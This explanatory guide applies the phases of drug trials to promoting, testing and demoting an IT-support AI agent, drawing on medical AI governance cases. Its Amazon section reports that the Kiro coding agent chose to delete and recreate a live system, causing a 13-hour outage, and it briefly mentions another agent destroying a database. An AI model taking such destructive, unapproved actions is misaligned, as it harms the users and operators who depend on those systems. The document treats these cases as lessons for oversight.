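An agent's failure rate doesn't show whether the IT desk works better with the agent than without it. An agent that gets 98% of tickets right could still slow the desk down if technicians spend too long checking its work. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because many patients recover whether or not they take a new drug. They therefore test drugs in phases that lead up to a direct comparison between patients who receive the drug and patients who don't.

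### What researchers ask in each phase

Researchers first test a drug in the laboratory and on animals. In the United States, the developer then sends the results and its study plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them before trials in people can begin. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each phase.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that go on |
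|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20–100 volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does the drug show signs of working, and what side effects do patients have? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does the drug benefit a specific group of patients? | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
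| 4 | What problems appear in wider use? | Several thousand patients | After approval | |

If these shares applied in sequence, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 would get through phase 3. CenterWatch's *major problems leading to phase 3 failures*, an undated trade article, reports that 38% of phase 3 trials failed over a decade, and its figures for all three phases imply a higher success rate of about 17 in 100. Part of the difference may come from counting trials instead of drugs.

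Clinical trials, like deployment tiers, expose more people to risk only as evidence accumulates. Larger groups also reveal rarer harms. By the rule of three, if none of 50 people in phase 1 has a serious reaction, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. The same result among 1,500 patients in phase 3 lowers the upper bound to 0.2%.

Phase 3 also adds random assignment, which a larger phase 2 would lack. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which is the standard treatment or a placebo (an inactive copy). Apart from chance differences, both groups then have the same mix of ages, illnesses and other characteristics, including those nobody thought to record. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. A pilot without a comparison group can't provide this evidence, however long it runs.

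### Rules that researchers set in advance

A trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets out who may take part, how many people the trial needs, how long it lasts and how researchers will analyze the data. Researchers also choose a primary endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug worked, such as survival after a year. A team testing an agent on an IT desk could choose from many endpoints, including speed, repeat tickets, cost and employee satisfaction. If the agent made no difference to any of ten unrelated measures and the team tested each at the usual 5% level, it would still have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

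Many large trials have an independent safety board of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the developer. During the trial, the board sees the results for each group, which the people running the trial usually can't see. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, clearly works, or no longer has a realistic chance of success.

Stopping rules set how strong the evidence must be for the board to stop a trial early. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, a trial with a single check at the halfway point stops early for success only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than about 0.5% of the time. The final analysis then uses a threshold of about 4.8%, which keeps the overall risk of a false success at 5%. Boards often accept weaker evidence when stopping a trial for harm. The FDA can also delay or stop a trial by ordering a "clinical hold",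 for example when participants face an unreasonable risk, but it rarely does so.

Researchers run a non-inferiority trial when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to use and only needs to work about as well as the old one. They decide in advance how much worse the new treatment may be, and accept it only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse than that margin. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial will often find none even when the new treatment is much worse. This design suits many office agents, because companies adopt them to save time rather than to reduce mistakes.

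### Two adaptations to medical AI

In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), Park, Jackson and four colleagues at IBM adapted clinical trial phases to AI tools for hospitals. You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues published another version in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025. Anbil and Khot describe the 2025 version in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (2026). The table summarizes the evidence each version requires.

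| Phase | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Studies of users' work, checks of the data, accuracy on past cases | No such phase |
| 1 | Safety: the right settings for the intended use, usability tests with invented cases | Safety: tests on past records or in silent running, with results for different groups of patients |
| 2 | Efficacy: trials by intended users in a controlled medical setting | Efficacy: accuracy on live data, with the output hidden from most or all staff |
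| 3 | A clinical trial against the standard of care | Effectiveness: wider use in several settings, compared with the standard of care |
| 4 | Monitoring for declining performance and new harms | Monitoring, followed by updates or withdrawal where necessary |

Park and colleagues argue that a phase 3 trial should compare people who have the tool with people who don't, rather than the tool with people. For example, the IT agent and the technicians might each resolve 94% of tickets correctly when working separately. Technicians who use the agent could reach 97% by catching its mistakes, or fall to 91% by trusting it too much. Testing the agent and the technicians separately would not show which happens.

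In phase 2, Park and colleagues measure intermediate results, such as time spent on paperwork. These help researchers decide whether a full trial is worthwhile and how many people it needs. Park and colleagues also recommend that developers not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

You et al. distinguish efficacy, the benefit under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, the benefit in ordinary practice. One of their phase 3 examples is a tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients, which Stanford and Mass General Brigham tried in several specialties. The evaluation compares the drafts with notes that clinicians wrote themselves and measures clinicians' burnout. Teams consider costs from the early phases so that they don't keep piloting tools the hospital could never afford to expand.

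The names of the early phases can be misleading, because people take the drug in phase 1 of a drug trial, but the tool affects nobody in phase 1 of this framework. One phase 2 example is a system that predicted emergency admissions while its users couldn't see the predictions. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate, but it can't measure efficacy in the drug-trial sense, because a hidden prediction can't help a patient. By the standards of drug testing, the IT desk's silent run is still laboratory work, and phase 1 starts with its supervised pilot.

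### How hospitals run their gates

Duke University's hospital system, Duke Health, reviews its AI tools through a program called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe its four phases:

1. **Model development.** The team tests the model on past cases.
2. **Silent evaluation.** The model runs on live data without alerting clinicians.
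3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** A small group of users works with the model, and the team compares its performance and adoption with an existing standard.
4. **General deployment.** The model becomes part of normal work, and the team regularly checks for declining performance.

The program began managing models in January 2021 and had 52 by the following year (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022, *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*). A committee and three specialized subcommittees review the evidence (Duke AI Health, *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*).

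Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for a faster type of review, lists the evidence a team might present, including results on new patients, a check against a small sample of patient charts, and an assessment of the possible effects of false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations. The team also supplies a training plan, a monitoring plan and criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Setting those criteria early is sensible because, after a year of use, staff may depend on the tool and find reasons to keep it. At a later checkpoint, the team reports how the tool has performed, whether clinicians use it and how it has affected care.

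The checklist contains no numerical thresholds, so the strictness of the gate depends on the committee. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI, uses fixed thresholds to choose among approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection.

At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, a central committee hears each proposal for clinical AI and appoints a subcommittee to examine it. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report that this process led to ten successful deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications. Replacing a model with a better version counts as another deployment. A tool was retired when it still worked but the hospital no longer needed it. For example, one model predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that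 managers could call in an extra doctor. It became unnecessary when patient numbers rose so much that the hospital increased its daily staffing.

This gate stopped one candidate, while most drugs fail in testing, but that doesn't necessarily make it more lenient, because the two records count different things. UW Health's figures include only projects that reached the committee, so they miss any weak ideas that doctors dropped before filling in the form. Drug figures also leave out early failures, but they start at phase 1, before researchers know how the drug affects people, whereas a hospital model often reaches the committee after its developer has tested it on thousands of past cases. Liao and colleagues also don't count tools that a hospital removes for errors or poor performance as retired, and they don't give a separate count of these.

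An organization that wants to know how selective its gate is should record every proposal from the start. In a hypothetical example, staff propose 40 agents, 11 reach the committee, and 10 go live. The committee rejected only 9% of the agents it saw, but the whole process eliminated 75% of those proposed.

Many hospitals have no comparable process. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, report that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. Published frameworks often require staff and money that smaller hospitals don't have. Without these checks, hospitals can end up relying on a model that performs poorly. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm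 to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in a test at one large academic hospital, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

### Evidence that care improves

*Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that accuracy tests often fail to predict a tool's effect on care. Yet few tools go through a controlled comparison. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) cite a worldwide total of 86 randomized trials of machine learning by 2024. Another paper gives figures for approved products in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

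A track record can't replace such a comparison, because once staff act on a model's warnings, they change the outcomes that the hospital would use to judge it (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and 40 of them would get worse without help. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent 20 of those cases, only 20 patients get worse. The warnings now seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%, although the model is as accurate as before.

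Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomized trials where they are feasible. When they aren't, a hospital can look for a comparison within its normal operations. For instance, if it sends alerts only for patients whose risk score exceeds a threshold, it can compare patients just above and just below that threshold, who are nearly alike except for the alert. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

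In a 2024 study of an alert system at Stanford's hospital, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Patients just above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to need an emergency response team, move to intensive care or suffer cardiac arrest. The confidence interval ran from about 1 to 20 points, so the benefit could be small, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

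Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a sepsis model in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. They used data from before its introduction to estimate what the death rate among sepsis patients would have been without it. The actual rate was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 17%. The study had no randomized control group, so other changes in the same period could explain part of the improvement, and some of the researchers had helped develop the model. Still, the result is much better evidence of benefit than a high accuracy score. The Epic model was also a sepsis alert, which shows how much products of the same type can differ.

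### Where agents differ from drugs

A drug's chemical composition stays the same from phase 1 to phase 4, but an agent can change within a week. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that trials of a frozen model are a poor fit for systems built on language models. Users of these systems also learn and adapt. A hospital may eventually use many interacting models, so a trial of one in isolation would reveal little.

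Rosenthal and colleagues propose treating the model, its users, its interface and the process for updating it as one system, and evaluating that system continuously. They point to adaptive drug trials, in which researchers follow a plan for using each patient's results to adjust the treatment of later patients. An IT desk could similarly test its agent together with a fixed procedure for approving updates. A good result would be evidence for the whole arrangement but wouldn't prove that the latest version is sound. They acknowledge that continuous learning may be too risky for systems that act without human supervision. A company can also avoid much of the difficulty by keeping one version unchanged for the few months a trial lasts, if the vendor allows it.

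Local conditions also matter more for an agent than for a drug. A tablet has roughly the same effect in two hospitals with different computer systems, if patients take it. *Place-based evidence for clinical artificial intelligence implementation* (Hogg, Gunatilleke and Maniatopoulos, 2025) argues that the value of clinical AI depends on its context, which makes traditional evidence from elsewhere less useful. An IT agent that works well at a company with tidy account records may do badly at one where half the staff have two accounts. A vendor's trial is still a good reason to try the agent, but the buyer needs its own results before giving the agent much authority.

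The typical numbers of participants in clinical trial phases don't carry over to AI agents either. *From scanner to scalpel* warns against judging a medical algorithm's maturity by a fixed number of patients, because developers may have trained it on millions of past records without ever using it in live care. The number of cases a trial needs depends on how common the relevant mistakes are and how precisely the organization must measure their rate.

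Agents are easier to test than drugs in some ways. A company can restore a test system and run the same ticket 100 times under identical conditions, which researchers can't do with a drug and a patient. It can also switch an agent off within minutes. A full trial would probably cost more than it is worth for an agent that labels tickets or drafts replies for a technician to edit.

The company has no outside authority like the FDA, so its trial needs a safety board whose members don't report to the deployment owner.

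### A trial for the IT-support agent

Suppose the agent has done well in limited deployment and the company must decide whether to use it for everyone. The company randomly assigns its employees to two equal groups. Technicians handle one group's tickets with the agent, under the rules proposed for production, and the other group's tickets without it. Each group submits about 1,000 tickets a week, twice the agent's volume in limited deployment.

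Two teams of technicians swap groups every week, so that a stronger team doesn't give one group an advantage. Keeping the teams separate within each week also prevents time that the agent saves from speeding up service for the comparison group. The company then writes a short protocol:

| Item | Decision before the trial |
|---|---|
| Accuracy endpoint | Share of tickets with a wrong action, which auditors judge without knowing the group |
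| Speed endpoint | Time from the employee's request to a working solution |
| Requirement for success | Accuracy no more than two percentage points worse, and a shorter typical wait |
| Duration | Eight weeks of tickets, then four weeks to look for delayed harm |
| Safety board | A statistician, an internal auditor and a manager from outside IT |
| Reason to pause at once | The agent gives someone access to another person's account |
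| Early success | Not allowed, because some harm takes weeks to appear |

The auditors need to judge the technicians' work as carefully as the agent's. In a study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, an AI system and human reviewers extracted data for hospital quality reports. The AI was right in nearly half the cases where they disagreed.

The number of tickets to audit depends mainly on the accuracy margin. If both groups have the same error rate p and the margin is δ, a standard formula for the number in each group is:

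n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of accepting an agent that is exactly two points worse to 2.5%. The value 0.84 gives an agent that is as accurate as the technicians an 80% chance of passing. With an error rate of 6% and a margin of two points, n is about 2,200 tickets per group. Because some employees submit several similar tickets, a fifth is added, for a total of about 2,700 per group. Auditing all 5,400 tickets at three minutes each takes 270 hours.

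A one-point margin would require a sample four times as large. But in a week of 2,000 tickets, the two-point margin permits up to 40 additional tickets with errors. The risk owner should explicitly agree to that number before the trial begins.

The table shows how the company would interpret four possible accuracy results. The intervals allow for similar tickets from the same employee.

| Audited tickets per group | Errors without the agent | Errors with the agent | Difference in points (95% interval) | Accuracy requirement |
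|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 6.0% | 3.5% | −2.5 (−3.7 to −1.3) | Met, and the agent's group is better |
| 2,700 | 6.0% | 6.5% | +0.5 (−0.9 to +1.9) | Met |
| 2,700 | 6.0% | 7.0% | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) | Not met |
| 270 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 (−4.4 to +4.4) | Not met, because the trial is too small |

The company doesn't have to abandon the agent if it fails to meet the requirement. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes deciding at each stage whether to expand, revise or stop. The company might, for example, keep the agent in limited deployment and find out which types of ticket account for the extra errors.

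Assigning whole departments would be easier to explain to staff, but it could make the trial much less informative because tickets from one department involve the same software, managers and habits. With ten departments in each group and a similarity within departments, r, of only 0.005, even an unlimited number of tickets would provide no more information than 2,000 independent ones, which is fewer than the trial needs.

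A company that doesn't want to keep the agent from half its employees for three months could use a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs that Park and colleagues list. Every department eventually receives the agent, but in random order. The analysis compares departments that already have the agent with those still waiting, and adjusts for changes over time. As in the earlier design, similar tickets within departments are a problem, so the trial works best with many departments. A company that already plans to introduce the agent department by department can randomize the order at almost no cost, and it will learn more than if the most enthusiastic managers go first.

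Neither design can rule out rare disasters. Even if the agent's 2,700 audited tickets include no reset for an impostor, the upper bound on such resets is about 0.1% of tickets, or two a week at full volume. The company therefore needs the identity check and the block on administrator accounts, however well the agent does in the trial.

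## Demotion, and fresh evidence after a change

An agent that passed its trial can perform worse six months later. The vendor may have updated the model, or impostors may have found a story that gets them past the identity check. Before production starts, the company should decide what would make it withdraw some of the agent's authority and how it would do so.

### How a demotion works

For password resets, the triggers might look like this (the figures are invented):

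| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | One reset without an identity check | Software removes the reset tool at once |
| Error rate | Six or more wrong resets in a weekly audit of 200 | A technician must approve every reset again |
| Unfamiliar work | A ticket unlike any in the tests | That ticket goes to a technician |
| Spending | More than $200 in a day, against a usual $80 | The agent pauses until its owner has looked at the log |

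Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a limit or when unfamiliar input makes the system too uncertain. They use a rate so that ordinary errors don't push the agent back and forth between tiers. Once an agent works alone, though, hardly anyone corrects it, so an IT desk has to get the rate from audits. Incident reports aren't enough either. *AEGIS* points out that the US database of medical-device incidents can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

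Spending limits are simple to set, but organizations can easily forget them. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a failed coding project with Anthropic's Claude that cost Amazon $1.8 million, and spending that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Even a generous daily cap would probably have drawn attention sooner.

When a trigger fires at the IT desk, the demotion could go like this:

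1. The software blocks the reset tool and cancels the agent's credential for it.
2. New reset tickets go to technicians, and any approved action that hasn't run yet expires.
3. Technicians take over open tickets, starting with those the agent left half done. If it had cancelled an old password but not yet sent the new one, the employee is locked out.
4. Technicians recheck the resets the agent has made since the last good audit.
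5. The person on call records what happened and looks for the cause.

The remedy depends on the cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish between a decline in the agent, a change in the experts' methods, and a change in the scoring. If the security team bans a program, technicians will start correcting installations that were right the week before. Restoring the agent's previous version wouldn't help, because the agent needs the new rule.

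A demoted skill in the Digital Apprentice must meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization from a person before it returns to its old tier. The condition that its correction rate improve over three windows is then almost useless, because after a window with a 10% rate, any lower rate three windows later counts as an improvement. Whether the correction rate qualifies therefore depends mostly on the fixed ceiling.

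### Automatic demotion and its false alarms

The main reason to let software demote an agent but not promote it is that a mistaken promotion can do more harm. It may give an impostor access to someone's email, while a mistaken demotion wastes technicians' time and the company can reverse it. Promotion can also wait until Monday, but a faulty agent can do a lot of damage over a weekend. And the deployment owner will be tempted to wait for another week of data before demoting a faulty agent.

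False alarms still cost money. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 resets a week with a steady true error rate of 1%, and technicians audit 200 of them. The table compares three possible demotion triggers.

| Wrong resets in 200 that trigger a demotion | False alarms per year at a 1% error rate | Chance of catching a rise to 4% in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 81% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 69% |

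Putting technicians back on approvals costs $2,000 a week, so a false alarm costs $8,000 if the agent needs four weeks of fresh evidence to return. A real rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% causes 30 extra wrong resets a week, which cost $1,500 at $50 each. For ordinary mistakes, a very sensitive trigger therefore costs more than it saves. Letting the agent return sooner helps more than loosening the trigger. For about $1,600, the team could go back to approvals for two days while it audits another 400 recent resets against a passing score set beforehand.

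None of this applies to the triggers in the first row, where one failure could expose the whole company. After a failure that serious, taking the tool away is safer than requiring approval. If the agent's error rate is 4% and technicians catch 60% of its errors, 16 wrong resets in 1,000 still reach employees' accounts, compared with 10 when the agent worked alone with a 1% error rate.

A company with 100 agents and the middle trigger would have about 80 false alarms a year. Staff who get one or two a week may stop taking them seriously. The company probably needs triggers that are harder to set off for harmless agents, so that staff still respond to alarms from the others.

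### Amazon adds approvals

Amazon tightened its controls after a series of failures, but the company and its critics disagree about whether AI caused them. The first occurred in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires such approval.

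Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The incident affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon added safeguards anyway, including mandatory peer review for production access. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

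Both accounts agree that the access was too broad, which is what matters for a promotion gate. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same system. An agent that uses its operator's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. The peer review rule is in effect a demotion, since changes that one engineer and an agent could make alone now need a second person.

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail site in one week, and one of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting about them. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and announced "controlled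 friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (The Safety Mag) reports that the friction applied to about 335 systems for 90 days. Treadwell also reportedly wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. If this account is right, demoting the agent would have changed little, because it was only giving advice. Amazon would instead have needed an up-to-date wiki and a limit on how much one engineer's change could break.

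The evidence for wider use seems to have been mostly adoption figures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon aimed for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked adoption closely. High adoption shows that engineers find the tools useful or that their managers insist on them, but not what an agent does with permission to delete a live system. David Loker, whose company sells code review software, told Fortune that higher output is easy to measure but its later consequences are not (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison.

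Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026) says in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses.

Quinn (2026), a cloud-cost consultant, raises a useful objection to the peer review rule in a sarcastic post, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. The rule requires reviewers, and Amazon had been laying off thousands of employees. Demoting an agent also moves work back to people, so staff must be available to do it.

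### Commonwealth Bank keeps its staff

Commonwealth Bank of Australia nearly lost that option. In July 2025 it announced 90 job cuts, including 45 in customer service that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank argued that the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* gives the claimed reduction as 2,000 calls a week, though The Market Online describes this as a reduction the bank expected.

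But employees said that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union had an interest in showing that the jobs were needed, but in August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and the 45 roles were not redundant, as *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports. The bank's chief executive apologized, and the affected staff could choose to stay.

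The bank seems to have measured the work the bot took on but not the work left for staff. If a bot answers 2,000 calls while customers make 3,000 more, the staff are busier. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) notes that the bank wanted the bot for simple queries, so the calls that still reached people were probably the longer ones. And 2,000 calls is not much work for 45 people. With a 37.5-hour week, each call would have to last about 50 minutes to fill their time, although the bank may have counted other savings too.

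The bank would have had better evidence if it had compared total working hours, including overtime, with those of similar teams without the bot. It could also have waited. A company that dismisses its technicians as soon as an agent reaches production can still set up automatic demotion, but no one will be left to handle the tickets when the agent is demoted.

Greenberg's *Governance Failures Will Drive AI Agent Abandonment* reports Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027, which implies many more reversals. The forecast will be hard to check because few companies announce demotions.

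### Which changes need fresh evidence

An agent's evidence belongs to one version doing one kind of work for one group of users. After a change, some of it still applies. The World Economic Forum wants new evidence for any expansion of an agent's scope, tools, autonomy or authority. Requalification can be lighter for other changes, and an organization could grade them like this:

| What changed | Examples at the IT desk | Evidence required |
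|---|---|---|
| Something small, with the same tools and users | A reworded reply, a corrected help page, a permission removed | Rerun all tests |
| How the agent does its present work, or for whom | A new model version, rewritten instructions, a new office with similar tickets | Rerun all tests, then a new limited deployment beside the old version |
| What the agent can do, where a mistake is serious | First access to payroll, a tool that deletes accounts, a move into HR requests | Full restart with silent running and a supervised pilot |

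When a change fits two rows, the stricter row applies. Only the new work restarts, so an agent given its first payroll task can keep resetting ordinary passwords, as long as the rerun tests show that the new tool hasn't affected those resets.

If each new version is allowed to score one percentage point below the one before it, the tenth could score ten points below the agent the risk owner approved. The team should therefore compare each version's score with a fixed reference, such as the score at the last full promotion.

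A vendor may update a model without changing its name or involving the organization that uses it. The organization should ask the vendor for fixed versions with advance notice of their retirement, and run the same few hundred test tickets every week to detect unannounced changes.

A model update can also affect many agents at once. The World Economic Forum warns that a single vulnerability in a shared model can spread through all of an organization's agents, as can one in shared tools or supporting software. If a company runs 40 agents on one model, an update that makes the model skip checks could lead the company to demote all 40 at once, even though each passed its own gate. The company needs a list of which agents use which model. It can then update a harmless agent first, such as one that labels tickets, and update those with the most authority last.

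### Changes approved in advance

If every update needed a new decision by the risk owner, the company would either fall behind on updates or stop asking for decisions. The FDA faced this problem with medical AI, so it introduced predetermined change control plans and issued guidance on them in August 2025. A manufacturer describes in advance the modifications it intends to make and the criteria each must meet. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within it need no further submission. The EU has no equivalent procedure.

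An IT desk could do the same internally. The risk owner might approve in advance any minor update of the current model, provided it scores no more than one point below the fixed reference, never skips an identity check, and starts with 5% of employees while the old version stays ready. Each update would still go through the tests and the limited deployment, but nobody would have to wait for a signature. A switch to another vendor's model would fall outside the plan.

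The FDA's guidance leaves manufacturers to work out which measurements and thresholds to use. *AEGIS* (2026), by researchers in Stockholm, turns such a plan into software. Each time someone retrains a model, the software runs through a list of checks in order. In the researchers' test on sepsis prediction, the main ones were:

1. **Reject** the new model if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it identifies, is below 0.65.
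2. Send it to **clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723.
3. Give **conditional approval** if the new patients' data differ moderately from earlier data, with a drift score of 0.30 to 0.70.
4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate alarm covers the model already in use and can go off whatever is decided about the new one. The researchers ran 11 rounds on patient records. They used real data from one hospital for the first six, then created problems on purpose.

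| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | A second hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean, but with contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 severely distorted records | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

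The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce each decision, so the results confirm little more than that the rules work as written. Round 10 is still a good argument for checking several measures, because the model missed more than half the sepsis patients while its ranking accuracy (AUC) was 0.912, almost unchanged from 0.922 at the start.

The approval in round 8 is harder to defend. AEGIS approved a new model that was slightly less sensitive than the one that went to review in round 7. Without the alarm mechanism, the same rules would have sent this model to review too. The researchers argue that trouble with the current model is a reason to deploy an acceptable new one sooner. But the new model was tested on a fixed set of patients, and passing that test doesn't show that it would handle the distorted data better. An IT desk that borrows the scheme should probably still send such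 a model to review.

A further test used real differences between two hospitals. The drift score never gave a false alarm at the 0.30 threshold, but it detected none of the shifts in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500. The score also measures only whether the incoming data look different. If the company starts to require a manager's consent for remote access, the tickets will look the same but the right answer will have changed, and only an audit would reveal the agent's mistakes.

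The most useful part of AEGIS for other organizations is that it separates the question of whether the new version may go live from the question of whether the current one is still safe. Sometimes the answer to both is no. For example, the vendor's new model might fail the IT desk's tests just as the old version starts to make mistakes. The company then has no good version to roll back to and needs technicians who can take over the agent's 1,000 weekly resets.

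## Stalled pilots and skipped gates

Many AI projects never leave the pilot. This may be because promotion gates are too slow and strict, or because the projects lack data, a connection to the company's systems or a clear benefit. If a project lacks data, loosening the gate adds risk without fixing the problem.

### What the federal inventories count

The best public data comes from the US government. Most federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry gives a stage. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), "pre-deployment" means the agency is still developing or buying the system, "pilot" means a limited test, and "retired" means the agency has dropped a use it listed the previous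 year.

OMB's latest combined inventory, published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries for 2025. The counts in this table come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reconstruction of OMB's file.

| Stage | Entries | Share of entries with a known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 45% |
| Pilot | 440 | 13% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 32% |
| Retired | 314 | 10% |

That leaves 338 entries without a stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, exactly 338 more than the table does, so it probably includes the entries without a stage. Between 29% and 38% of the whole list is in operation, depending on how many of those entries are.

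Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) similarly finds that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage are pilots or in pre-deployment. The list grew by 69% in a year, so many entries are new, and the 60% figure doesn't measure how many projects have stalled. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it started to report research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

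A snapshot also can't show how many pilots succeed. A list with 440 pilots could come from agencies that start 880 a year and decide on each after six months, or from agencies that start 220 a year and let each run for two years. The 314 retired entries equal about 15% of the previous year's list, but the totals don't show how many had ever been in routine use.

To calculate a promotion rate, someone would have to follow each entry from year to year. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025, but used them to study risk labels, not stages. Some agencies don't give their entries permanent identification numbers, which makes them harder to track. The inventory also covers every kind of AI, not just agents.

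A company can get a better figure from its own records by checking on all the pilots that began in one quarter a year later. Suppose 20 began, and six are now in production, nine have ended and five are still pilots. The promotion rate is 30%, and the five undecided pilots deserve attention first. The nine that ended may be a good result if they showed that those agents weren't worth having.

### The claim that 95% of projects fail

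The most quoted figure on stalled AI comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT. According to *The Deployment Wall*, the report found that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, based on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments.

People often repeat this as "95% of AI projects fail", but MIT's measure would also put a successful pilot in the 95% if it had no visible effect on profit. Suppose the IT desk's pilot saves technicians five hours a week in total. At $40 an hour, that is about $10,000 a year, too little to notice in a large company's accounts. The technicians' salaries also stay the same, so the company saves money only if it reduces overtime or hires fewer people.

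The figure therefore doesn't measure how many pilots reach production. An agent can go into production because it shortens waiting times, even if nobody ever calculates its effect on profit. The sample is also hard to interpret because it combines interviews, survey answers and deployments, which aren't a random sample of pilots. Without a similar figure for ordinary software projects, it's hard to tell how much of the 95% is specific to AI.

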